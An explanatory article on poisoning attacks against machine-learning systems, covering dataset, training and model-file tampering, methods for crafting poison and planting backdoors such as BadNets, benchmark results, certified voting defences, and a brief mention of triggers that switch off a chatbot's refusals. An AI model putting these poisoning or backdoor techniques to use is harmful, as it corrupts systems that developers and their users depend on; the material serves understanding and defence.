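# Poisoning attacks on AI systems before and during training, and how red teams test for them

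## What is attacked when an AI system is poisoned?

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with something that goes into an AI system while it is being built, most often the examples it learns from, so that the finished system has a flaw the attacker wants. The flaw may be obvious, as when a spam filter starts blocking everyone's ordinary mail. It may also be hidden, so that the system works normally until it encounters a particular word, pattern or date, called the *trigger*, and then does what the attacker chose. Security researchers call this behaviour a *backdoor*.

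*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. The best-known incident involves Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay kept learning from the people who talked to it and picked up offensive statements from them, and Microsoft took it down after about a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Microsoft and Google were both updating live systems on material that strangers sent in, which made the attacks unusually easy.

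### Making a model

Almost every current AI system is built with *machine learning*. A program learns to recognise a stop sign, for example, by extracting patterns from examples rather than following rules that someone wrote down. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a Harvard report on AI security for policymakers, uses road signs as its running example, and they illustrate the steps in this process well.

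Engineers first collect a dataset of thousands of photographs, each with a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". They then take a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which determine what label the function gives each photograph. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. The training algorithm runs photographs through the function, measures how far each answer is from the label in the dataset (the *loss*), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

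In symbols, write $\theta$ for the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the answer to input $x$, and $y$ for the label on file. Over $n$ examples, training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Training lowers the loss $L$ by repeating one small change to the weights $\theta$, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets how far to move the other way. After enough steps, the engineers stop and save the weights to a file. For anyone downstream, this file is the model, which a car or a web server loads and runs. A copy of the weights saved during or after training is called a *checkpoint*.

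The label $y_i$ is whatever the dataset contains, and the formula has no term for whether that label is true, so the algorithm will fit a false one as readily as a true one.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same loop in stages. *Pre-training*, by far the largest stage, needs no human labels because the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment, and the text already contains the right answer. Developers scrape a wide range of websites to get enough text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion fragments. *Fine-tuning* follows, using a smaller, better set of data that includes example answers for the model to imitate and human judgements about which of two answers is preferable. One company may do the pre-training, a second the fine-tuning and a third the application that customers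 see, so many people handle what goes into the finished system.

### Three assets, and where backdoors fit

Comiter sorts poisoning attacks by the asset the attacker tampers with: the dataset, the algorithm that learns from it, or the resulting model. These assets correspond to the steps above.

*Dataset poisoning* means adding, changing or relabelling training examples. Comiter gives the toy example of a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and reject Bob. An attacker replaces some of the pictures labelled "Alice" with pictures of Bob, so the model learns to identify Bob as Alice and the lock opens for him. An attacker who knows how an organisation gathers its data can also poison it without breaking into a database, for example by staging scenes for the organisation's cameras to record. This works even if the cameras and storage are secure.

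*Algorithm poisoning* means tampering with the training process. Comiter's example is *federated learning*, in which many participants, often phone owners, compute updates on their own data and a central server combines them. A participant can attack the model by sending in a malicious update. The category can also include tampering with the training code, the loss, or the order in which examples arrive. Vassilev and colleagues mention attackers who modify the random number generator or one of the free third-party libraries that training programs rely on.

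*Model poisoning* means altering or replacing the model file. As Comiter puts it, a trained model is a file on a computer like any image or PDF, and an intruder can edit it or put another in its place. The developer may have checked every training example and it makes no difference. (NIST and many research papers also say "model poisoning" for malicious federated updates, and Comiter himself does so once. Those updates belong under algorithm poisoning, because the participant corrupts the training and never touches the finished file.)

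A backdoor is the result of an attack, and tampering with any of the three assets can produce one, so it does not belong on the list as a fourth item. For example, a sign reader might mistake any stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. The attacker could have added photographs of stickered stop signs, labelled "speed limit", to the dataset. A federated participant could have sent updates that push the weights towards the same association. Or someone could have obtained the finished file and retrained it a little before passing it on. Vassilev and colleagues describe published attacks of all three kinds. Each leaves the same backdoor in the weights, so a tester who finds it does not yet know how it got there, and a clean audit of the dataset does not rule one out. Many poisoning attacks involve no backdoor. The Alice-and-Bob lock, for example, is wrong about Bob without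 any trigger.

Some attacks are hard to assign to a single asset. TrojNN, an attack on finished models, works backwards from a trained network to a suitable trigger, then retrains the network on outside data that contains the trigger. This uses poisoned data, but the victim's own dataset stays clean, so the asset under attack is the model. Similarly, a federated participant may corrupt only the photographs on their own phone, and the server still receives nothing except an update. A sensible way to classify these attacks is by which of the developer's assets first departs from what it should have been. Comiter writes at one point that poisoning happens while the model is being learned, which hardly covers swapping a file afterwards. His broader phrase, about corrupting the process that creates the system, fits all three assets better.

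### Attacks on a finished model

Poisoning is related to a better-known attack that alters a model's input but leaves the model itself unchanged. Comiter calls this an *input attack*, and NIST calls it *evasion*. For example, a few well-placed pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a sign-recognition model misidentify it, even though nobody tampered with the training data, the algorithm or the model file. The model may still be highly accurate on ordinary signs. The attack works because the patterns a model learns are brittle, and an attacker can search for a change that breaks them. For language models, the nearest equivalent is *prompt injection*, in which the attacker places instructions in text that the model will process while in use.

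An input attack has to be there in the input every time. Poison goes wherever the model goes, into every copy.

A backdoor attacker must act twice, first while the model is being made, to teach it to associate a trigger with a chosen output, and again later, to present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. A piece of tape on a road sign can look the same in a backdoor attack as in an attack on the input alone. The input attack exploits a weakness that training left by accident, whereas the backdoor attacker creates the weakness and chooses the tape in advance.

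Attacks on retrieval systems are harder to classify. Many chatbots look up documents when they answer, and an attacker can steer the answer by planting a document. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide for software developers from a non-profit security foundation, recommended in its May 2024 version that such document stores get the same protection as training data, since both control what the model does. That is sound security advice, but a planted document never changes the model's weights, and deleting it ends the effect, so this is an attack on the model's input.

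### What attackers want and what they can reach

A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what they know. Claims about poisoning are hard to compare without one.

Attackers poison AI systems for several reasons. Some want the model to do badly on everything, so that people stop using it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, call this an *indiscriminate* attack, and NIST calls it an *availability* attack. It is the easiest kind to notice, because ordinary measures of accuracy fall. A subtler attacker wants the model to fail only on chosen inputs. Comiter gives the example of a military aircraft detector that fails to recognise certain enemy planes. A backdoor is more flexible still, because the attacker can decide later which inputs to add the trigger to. In a chatbot,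 the trigger may be a word that switches off the model's refusals, an aim that Vassilev and colleagues list separately as *misuse enablement*. Other attackers want private data, and poison the model so that it reveals more than it otherwise would about the people whose records it was trained on.

Cinà and colleagues also distinguish attackers who need one particular wrong answer from those who will accept any wrong answer. Making a model mistake a stop sign for any other sign is easier than making it mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign every time.

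Some aims do not require a trained model. *Erode Dataset Integrity*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS, describes adversaries who corrupt part of a dataset so that its users lose trust in it and waste effort correcting it. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS as a catalogue of techniques against AI systems.

The public web is the route open to the most attackers, since anyone who can publish or edit a page that developers scrape may get text into a training set. More directly, an attacker can post a doctored version of an existing open dataset for others to download, a technique MITRE calls *Publish Poisoned Datasets*.

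Contractors can have more direct access to the data and the training process. Companies that build private datasets often hire outside firms to label them, and MITRE's *Data*, another ATLAS entry, classifies tampering with those labels as a supply-chain compromise. Some clients outsource the training itself. Cinà and colleagues point out that these clients supply the data and can test the finished model's accuracy on held-out examples, but the contractor controls the whole training process.

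Participants contribute to training as a normal part of how the system runs. They include phone owners in federated learning and users whose conversations help train the next version. OWASP gives the example of fake accounts that post glowing reviews until a recommendation system promotes the product.

An insider, or someone who has stolen an insider's password, can potentially reach all three assets. OWASP warns that AI development environments are more vulnerable than they look because they hold real data where ordinary software teams would use dummy data, and because staff install add-on software there that the usual supply-chain checks typically do not scan.

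Distributors handle the model after training. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers people who post a poisoned variant of an existing open model to a public registry, where a victim may download it.

Attackers with the same access can differ in how much they know. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the data and the model, while in a *black-box* attack they have little or none. White-box results show defenders the worst case, but they can make an attack look more practical than it is. According to Cinà and colleagues, in most black-box poisoning the attacker trains a stand-in model on similar data, designs the poison against that model, and relies on it working on the real target too.

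Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over training. They also write that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. These statements are consistent because attackers can have very different degrees of control over training. Placing a few documents on the web is much easier than rewriting a laboratory's training code.

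### How other taxonomies divide the subject

Comiter's 2019 division is coarse. Three later, more detailed schemes are widely used, and they divide the subject differently.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They divide poisoning of systems that predict or classify into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. The first three names describe an effect and the last describes a means, so the classes overlap. For example, a participant in federated learning who plants a backdoor commits both backdoor and model poisoning. The NIST index lists model poisoning under three identifiers, one each for availability, integrity and supply chain.

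MITRE's ATLAS classifies attacks by what the attacker does. Its entry *Poison Training Data* covers changes to data or labels. *Poison AI Model* covers direct edits to the weights, training on poisoned data, further fine-tuning and other interference with training, so it includes attacks that Comiter divides among all three assets. It is part of a broader entry, *Manipulate AI Model*, which also covers changes to the model's architecture and malware that runs when somebody loads the file. A single real attack would fall under several entries, such as one for poisoning a model and another for publishing it, so ATLAS is better suited to incident reports than to explanations.

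OWASP uses "broad model poisoning" for any change to training data, code, configuration or weights during development. Within this category, it distinguishes backdoors from *sabotage*, which affects regular inputs. The category covers nearly the same targets as Comiter's three assets. The name is confusing because OWASP also uses "model poisoning" for direct changes to the model.

The same event can therefore go by several names:

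| What happened | Comiter | Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | MITRE's ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone added mislabelled examples to the dataset | Dataset poisoning | Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | Data poisoning |
| A federated participant sent malicious updates | Algorithm poisoning | Model poisoning | Poison AI Model | Data or model poisoning |
| Someone changed the training code | Algorithm poisoning | Poisoning through source code control | Poison AI Model | Broad model poisoning |
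| Someone edited or swapped the finished file | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | Manipulate AI Model | Model poisoning |

The ATLAS column is partly inferred. *Poison AI Model* does not name federated learning or training code, though interference with the training process plainly includes both.

Classifying poisoning attacks by the asset they target is the better way to work out what to protect. A developer has three assets to guard, and checks on one do not cover the others. This classification leaves out the attacker's aims and means of access, so those need to be stated separately.

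### Two numbers

Experiments on backdoors nearly always report two figures. *Clean accuracy* is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants.

Suppose a tester has the sign reader with the sticker backdoor and a twin trained the same way without the poison. On 1,000 ordinary photographs, the poisoned model gets 940 right, a clean accuracy of 94%, and the twin gets 945. That difference of half a percentage point is well within chance for a test of this size, so it gives no reason for suspicion. The tester then shows both models 200 photographs of stop signs with the sticker on them. The poisoned model answers "speed limit" for 180, an attack success rate of 90%. The twin gives that answer for 4, or 2%, which shows how often the mistake would have happened without the poison. The 200 photographs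 should contain no real speed-limit signs, because correct answers would then be counted as successful attacks.

An attacker planting a backdoor wants the trigger to have a high success rate and clean accuracy to stay unchanged. A saboteur wants clean accuracy to collapse and uses no trigger, so there is no trigger success rate to measure. An attack on one particular photograph either succeeds or fails, so a meaningful success rate requires repeating the attack on many targets. These figures mean little without knowing how much data was altered, because a 90% success rate is far more worrying if it took a handful of altered photographs than if it took half the dataset.

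### What red teaming means here

In computer security, a *red team* is a group of people who have permission to attack a system and report its weaknesses to the owner. They act as a real adversary would, within limits the owner has agreed to. For AI, Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming more loosely, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. In practice, the phrase frequently means typing requests into a finished chatbot and looking for answers the developer meant to prevent. Some teams automate this by having one model write the prompts and another judge the replies. Both the manual and automated methods require only the ability to send queries to the chatbot.

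Testing for poisoning means trying to get something into the dataset, the training process or the model file, usually a harmless marked example known as a *canary*, and seeing whether anyone or anything stops it. To learn how it affects the model, testers may also have to pay for two training runs, one with the change and one without. Prompting alone is a poor substitute, because a tester who does not know the trigger could send a backdoored chatbot a million questions without finding it. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations can underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck would find. A poisoning attacker also knows the trigger, which is a further advantage over anyone testing the finished model.

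## How does poisoned data change what a model learns?

Suppose a classifier is trained on 100 examples each of two classes of numbers, A and B. The A examples average 0 and the B examples average 10. The classifier puts its threshold midway between the two averages, at 5, and labels numbers below it A and numbers above it B.

An attacker adds ten false examples, each with the value 60 and the label A. Class A now has 110 examples, with an average of 600/110, or about 5.45. The midpoint between 5.45 and 10 is about 7.73, so the classifier labels every input between 5 and 7.73 as A. If real B inputs spread around 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, its error rate on them rises from about 2% to about 18%. The attacker has removed none of the genuine examples, and fewer than 5% of the training examples are false.

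The attack works because distant examples pull an average more than typical ones do. Each unit that the attacker moves a false example to the right shifts the threshold right by 1/220 of a unit. If all ten were at 110, the two averages would be equal and the classifier could no longer separate the classes. If the developer threw out every value above 20, ten false examples could raise the threshold to at most about 5.91. If the classifier used medians instead of averages, the threshold would barely move.

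Real models have far more weights and no formula this simple, but the attacker's problem is still to find the examples that push the weights furthest in the desired direction.

### Searching for the best poison

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let $D_{\text{tr}}$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poison, and $D_{\text{val}}$ a set of ordinary examples on which the attacker measures the damage. In slightly simplified form:

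$$\max_{D_p} \; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\, \hat{\theta}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \theta\big)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training, run by a developer who does not know that some of the data is poisoned. On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses the poisoned data so that the resulting weights perform as badly as possible on clean inputs.

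An attacker with a narrower aim changes only the left-hand side. They give the validation examples the labels they want the model to output, then look for poison that makes the loss on those labels small. Muñoz-González and colleagues used this method to try to make a model read handwritten 8s as 3s. Poison making up less than 4% of the training data raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to about 50%, while the error rate on 3s rose only slightly.

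The two-level problem takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train a model to test each candidate poison. To improve a candidate, they also need to know how much the finished weights would shift if the poison changed slightly. In the threshold example, that number is 1/220. Calculus gives the answer for simple models whose loss has no false minima, but the calculation uses a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight. The calculation's running time grows with the cube of the number of weights, and its memory use grows with the square. The small digit-reading network in the same paper has more than 450,000 weights, so the matrix would have over 200 billion entries. The calculation also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, but developers of neural networks usually stop well before that.

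*Back-gradient optimisation* avoids this problem. The attacker trains the model for a limited number of steps, $T$, then works from the last step to the first, using the chain rule to calculate how each step depended on the poison. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the attacker recovers them by running gradient descent backwards, adding back each update that training subtracted. The calculation uses only the product of the matrix of second derivatives with one vector at a time, so the attacker never builds the full matrix. They use the result to decide which way to adjust the poisoned example, then train again and repeat. The time for each pass grows in proportion to $T$.

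Poisoning did a lot of damage to simple models. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained spam filters on 100 emails and found that an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could push the error of two linear filters up to 30%, and that of a small neural network up to 25%. A deeper network was much harder to damage. Adding ten optimised examples to 1,000 images of digits raised its error only slightly, whereas a linear classifier's error rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. The deep-network test was a proof of concept with less than 1% poison and only three of the ten digits, so it is weak evidence about larger attacks.

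### Wrong labels

In *label flipping*, the attacker gives an input the wrong label without changing the input itself, which requires no optimisation. A paid data labeller can do this, and so can a user of any product that learns from labels its users provide. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention PDFRate, an online service that checked PDF files for malware and let the people who submitted them confirm or dispute the result.

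Flipping labels at random does little damage. In the test where optimised poison raised the linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, random flips raised it only to 2.1%. The flips are scattered across the data, so each mislabelled example usually has plenty of correctly labelled neighbours to counteract it.

An attacker can do better by concentrating the wrong labels on one kind of input. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to ruin a classifier's accuracy on one kind of input without affecting the rest. The attacker cannot see the victim's training data or weights and can only add new examples, but needs a separate dataset of the same kind and enough computing power to train a comparable model on it. The attacker uses that model's internal representation of the images to sort the separate dataset into 100 clusters, picks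 one, and submits examples from it, all with the same wrong label.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The victim model, a large network already trained on another image collection, learned from 25,000 of these photographs. In the worst-hit cluster, 126 mislabelled photographs raised the error rate by 74 percentage points (the results table gives an average of 144 for this case). Across the five worst-hit clusters, with roughly as many false examples as genuine ones, the error rate rose by an average of 62 points. Accuracy on everything else fell by 1.3 points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

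The attack did about twice as much damage to the large network as to a small one trained on the same photographs, whereas ten poisoned digits had little effect on the deep network discussed earlier. A flexible model can fit a separate rule to each small region of its data, and Jagielski and colleagues suspect that larger models do this more. That could explain both results, because a few stray errors would have only local effects, while the model would learn a separate rule from a dense patch of errors. The attack also worked better when the attacker knew the victim's architecture, and the damage to the worst-hit cluster dropped to about 16 points when the attacker built the clusters with a different type of network.

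The clusters can also be groups of people. Jagielski and colleagues used the attack on a model that predicts income from census records, targeting Black women whose education ended with high school. The model's accuracy for this group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

The same paper proves that no algorithm can defend some learners against this attack. Suppose a model's predictions on each cluster depend only on the training examples in that cluster. With $n$ examples in $k$ clusters, the smallest cluster holds at most $n/k$ of them, so an attacker needs at most $n/k$ false examples to match the honest ones. The cluster then contains equal numbers of honest and false examples, and the learner has no way to tell which are which. Real networks do not fit the assumption exactly, and none of the attacks reduced accuracy on a cluster to zero. A person who checks a varied set of examples by hand could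 also spot the problem, but only if the set includes examples from the cluster under attack.

Existing filters gave inconsistent protection. In a face-recognition test, TRIM, a filter that discards training examples with unusually high loss, reduced the damage to one cluster from 48 points to zero, but the damage to another rose from 24 to 26.

### Correct labels, altered images

Someone reviewing the training data may notice wrong labels. A *clean-label attack* avoids this by using only poisoned examples whose labels look correct. The attacker can therefore post a slightly altered photograph of a frog online and let the developer's own staff label it "frog".

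*Feature collision*, an attack from 2018, exploits the way image classifiers work. The early layers of a network turn a photograph into a list of numbers called *features*, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in that space. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular photograph of an aeroplane, $x_t$, for a frog. They start from an ordinary frog photograph, $x_b$, and look for an image $x$ that still resembles the frog but has almost the same features as the aeroplane. Writing $\phi$ for the part of the network that computes features:

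$$x_p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the image towards the aeroplane's features, the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. When the victim trains on several such images labelled "frog", the decision boundary shifts to put them on the frog side, and the model classifies the aeroplane as a frog too. The attacker doesn't change any labels, but must know the exact photograph they want misclassified and the feature network, or a very similar one.

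Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-ran this attack much as its inventors had tested it, with 50 poisoned images and a network already trained on the same dataset. The network misclassified the target in 92% of trials.

*Gradient matching* suits a model that learns from scratch, whose features do not exist yet when the attacker makes the poison. The attacker works out which gradient step would teach a model to call the aeroplane a frog, then makes small changes to real frog photographs until training on them, with their correct labels, produces a step in nearly the same direction:

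$$\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_p),\, \text{frog}\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_t),\, \text{frog}\big)$$

This method is another shortcut for solving the two-level problem. Instead of following training to its end, the attacker relies on many small effects adding up. They need the target photograph and a stand-in model, but not the victim model's weights or random starting point. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the best-known version, *Witches' Brew*, by altering 500 of the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. It succeeded in 26% of trials.

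An attacker may gain little from making a model misread a single photograph. Jagielski and colleagues used the Witches' Brew attack to target 30 photographs at once with the same number of altered images. It succeeded on 7.2% of them when the targets were chosen at random from one class, and on 13.4% when they came from one cluster.

### How well the attacks hold up

The gap between 92% and 26% is due as much to differences in the tests as to differences in the attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that researchers had tested each attack on a different network, with different training procedures and sometimes on only one pair of classes, so nobody could tell which attack was stronger. Schwarzschild's team first reproduced the published conditions and then changed them one at a time.

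Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images. It fell to 7% when the target photograph was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for, which suggests the attack would be unreliable for hiding a real car from a camera. It succeeded less than 20% of the time against a network of a different design from the attacker's. Some of the supposedly "clean" images were also visibly altered, including a cat that was no longer recognisable as one.

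They then built a common benchmark that uses randomly chosen targets, limits how far any pixel may change, and averages 100 trials for each CIFAR-10 result. In one half, the victim takes a network already trained on other images and retrains only the last layer on poisoned data. In the other half, the victim trains a whole network from scratch.

| Attack | Conditions close to the original paper | Last layer only, attacker knows the network | Last layer only, attacker does not know it | Whole network from scratch |
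|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not run | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not run | not run | not run | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The polytope attacks surround the target's features with the features of several poisoned images, instead of moving every image's features toward the same point. The two backdoor attacks also need the input to contain a trigger after training.

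Most of the success rates are much lower in the two right-hand columns, which are closest to what an outsider would face. The ranking of attacks is also unstable. Against models trained from scratch, Bullseye polytope succeeded 2.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 44% on TinyImageNet, a different image collection. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the percentage of poisoned data, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, is a poor basis for comparing attacks. When they held it at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, some attacks got stronger and others weaker, with no consistent pattern.

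Poisoning can work much better than the benchmark results suggest, because the benchmark covers subtle changes to images and some attackers do not care about subtlety. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained a classifier on 1.28 million images after planting a crude backdoor, a large black square with a false label. Thirty-two poisoned images were enough for a 70% success rate. When the square was one pixel wide, 32 images had no effect, and the attack needed 1,281 to reach 67%. These results support the benchmark's main finding that a success rate means little without its set-up, but they also show that a very small share of bad data can be enough when nobody inspects it.

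### Outvoting the poison

A defence that stops current attacks may fail against new ones, so some researchers look for guarantees that hold regardless of what the poisoned data looks like. The standard method is *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The developer splits the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote of their predictions on every input.

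Suppose that 51 models vote 40 to 11 for "stop sign". Each training example belongs to one part, so an inserted example can affect only one model. Assume the worst, that a single bad example lets the attacker dictate that model's vote. Fourteen insertions could then move fourteen votes from the winner to the runner-up, which leaves 26 to 25, and the answer stands. A fifteenth could change it. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the answer is safe against

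$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, with one vote taken off the gap beforehand if a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part, so the same 40-to-11 vote withstands only seven alterations.

The guarantee requires a fixed function that assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content. If the developer instead assigned examples in order, inserting one near the top would shift every example after it and could change all 51 models. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds, so that a model whose data has not changed comes out the same.

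The guarantee holds without anyone knowing whether the original data was clean. If the vote on today's data is 40 to 11 and an attacker added at most 14 examples, the data without them would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the poisoning. The guarantee also applies to one input at a time, so the same 14 examples may have changed the answer to another input where the vote was closer.

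Splitting the training data among many models lowers accuracy, because each model trains on only a fraction of it. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images split into 50 parts, Levine and Feizi's ensemble classified 70% of test images correctly. For half of the test images, its answer was correct and provably would not change if an attacker inserted or deleted up to nine training images. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee for half of the test images fell to five changes, because weaker models disagree more. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, 1,200 parts gave 96% accuracy and a guarantee of 448 changes.

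Accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On the 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, Wang and Feizi measured 52.5% accuracy for a single model, 35.9% for three and 18.3% for sixteen. Three models can guarantee safety against at most one inserted image, which is very little protection for a 17-point loss of accuracy. Training the sixteen took less time than training the single model because Wang and Feizi made each network narrower, but classifying images took roughly six to eight times as long.

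In practice, voting often gives more protection than is guaranteed by the formula, because one bad example is rarely enough to corrupt a model. Sixteen-way voting cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 23% when 32 images carried the large black square, but made almost no difference when 384 did.

Much stronger guarantees are possible if the developer trusts the inputs and worries only about the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's version, with the labels split into 1,000 parts, kept 89% accuracy and withstood 392 flipped labels for half of the test images. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one flipped label is enough to change a model's prediction, and calculate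 how many flips each model would take. With 10 parts, they could guarantee safety against up to 26.5% more flips, for the median image, than the older calculation could with 1,000. Their main results are for infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation that makes the calculation exact, so they are some way from anything a company would deploy.

All of this is harder with large language models. To protect pre-training, a developer would have to train dozens of models, each on a small slice of the text, and run all of them for each word of each answer. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point to a problem with the guarantee itself. A chatbot writes one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each depends on those before it. If poison changes the third token, the votes for the fourth no longer apply, because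 the models cast them based on a different third token. The developer also can't treat whole answers as the options in the vote, because with 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker also argue that keeping every word the same is often the wrong goal, since an answer's wording can change without causing harm. They calculate how much poison it would take to produce a particular harmful output. Say 21 models vote on the account number for a payment. Thirteen choose the right account, six choose an invalid one, and two choose the attacker's. An attacker who captures four models can change the result to the invalid number, but needs to capture six to get the money.

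Ghitu and Wicker applied this to the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning, where training many versions of a model is practical. For an AI agent that calls software tools, they could rule out specific harmful calls even if an attacker changed up to 0.5% of the data. For models trained on human preferences between answers, they could guarantee exact wording over stretches of eight tokens. In practical backdoor tests, voting cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running all the models for every token slows the answers, a problem they leave open. The guarantees also cover only the fine-tuning data, so if all the voting models start from the same pre-trained model, poison in its training text can affect every one of them.

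## How is a backdoor planted, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

To plant a backdoor like the sticker on the stop sign, an attacker gets the model to train on a mixture of ordinary examples and triggered ones with false labels. Write $\tau(x)$ for an input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y^*$ for the attacker's answer. Training lowers the total loss over $n$ clean examples and $m$ triggered ones:

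$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(\tau(x_j)),\, y^*\big)$$

A model can get a low loss on both the clean and the triggered examples by detecting the sticker and changing its answer only when the sticker is present. Always giving the attacker's answer would lead to a high loss on the clean examples, and ignoring the sticker would lead to a high loss on the triggered ones. Large networks can usually learn to respond to the sticker in this way without getting much worse at anything else.

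Developers measure accuracy on held-out examples, which normally come from the same source as the clean data. If none of them has the sticker, the test measures only how the model behaves without it. Even if the sticker appeared by chance in one of every 10,000 test images, the backdoor could lower the score by at most 0.01 percentage points.

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) describes the same problem for a company that buys a trained network. The buyer knows what legitimate inputs look like but not what the trigger looks like, and has no clean version of the network for comparison. Networks without a backdoor also make occasional mistakes, so one strange answer doesn't prove tampering.

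### The first demonstrations

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays a contractor to train a network and accepts it if it scores well on examples the contractor has never seen. The customer also chooses the network's design, so the contractor cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to build one into the weights.

The first experiments used handwritten digits and tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in normal images. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Some filters in the backdoored network's first layer appeared to detect only the trigger.

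Gu and colleagues then trained a detector on 8,612 images of American road signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. All three versions of the detector classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

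The detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images, and the three backdoored detectors averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. These averages would probably satisfy a customer, but the bomb version's accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the detector without a backdoor. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect for each type of sign might have become suspicious.

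The contractor in this scenario controls the whole training process, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings to make the digit attack work. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker with much less control, who can add a few pictures to the training set of a face-recognition system but doesn't know the network or the rest of the data, about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

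In the simplest attack, the attacker took a photograph of one person, made five slightly noisy copies, and labelled the copies as somebody else. The trained system accepted the photograph, and new noisy copies of it, as the other person every time in all ten repetitions. This backdoor works only for that photograph and noisy copies of it.

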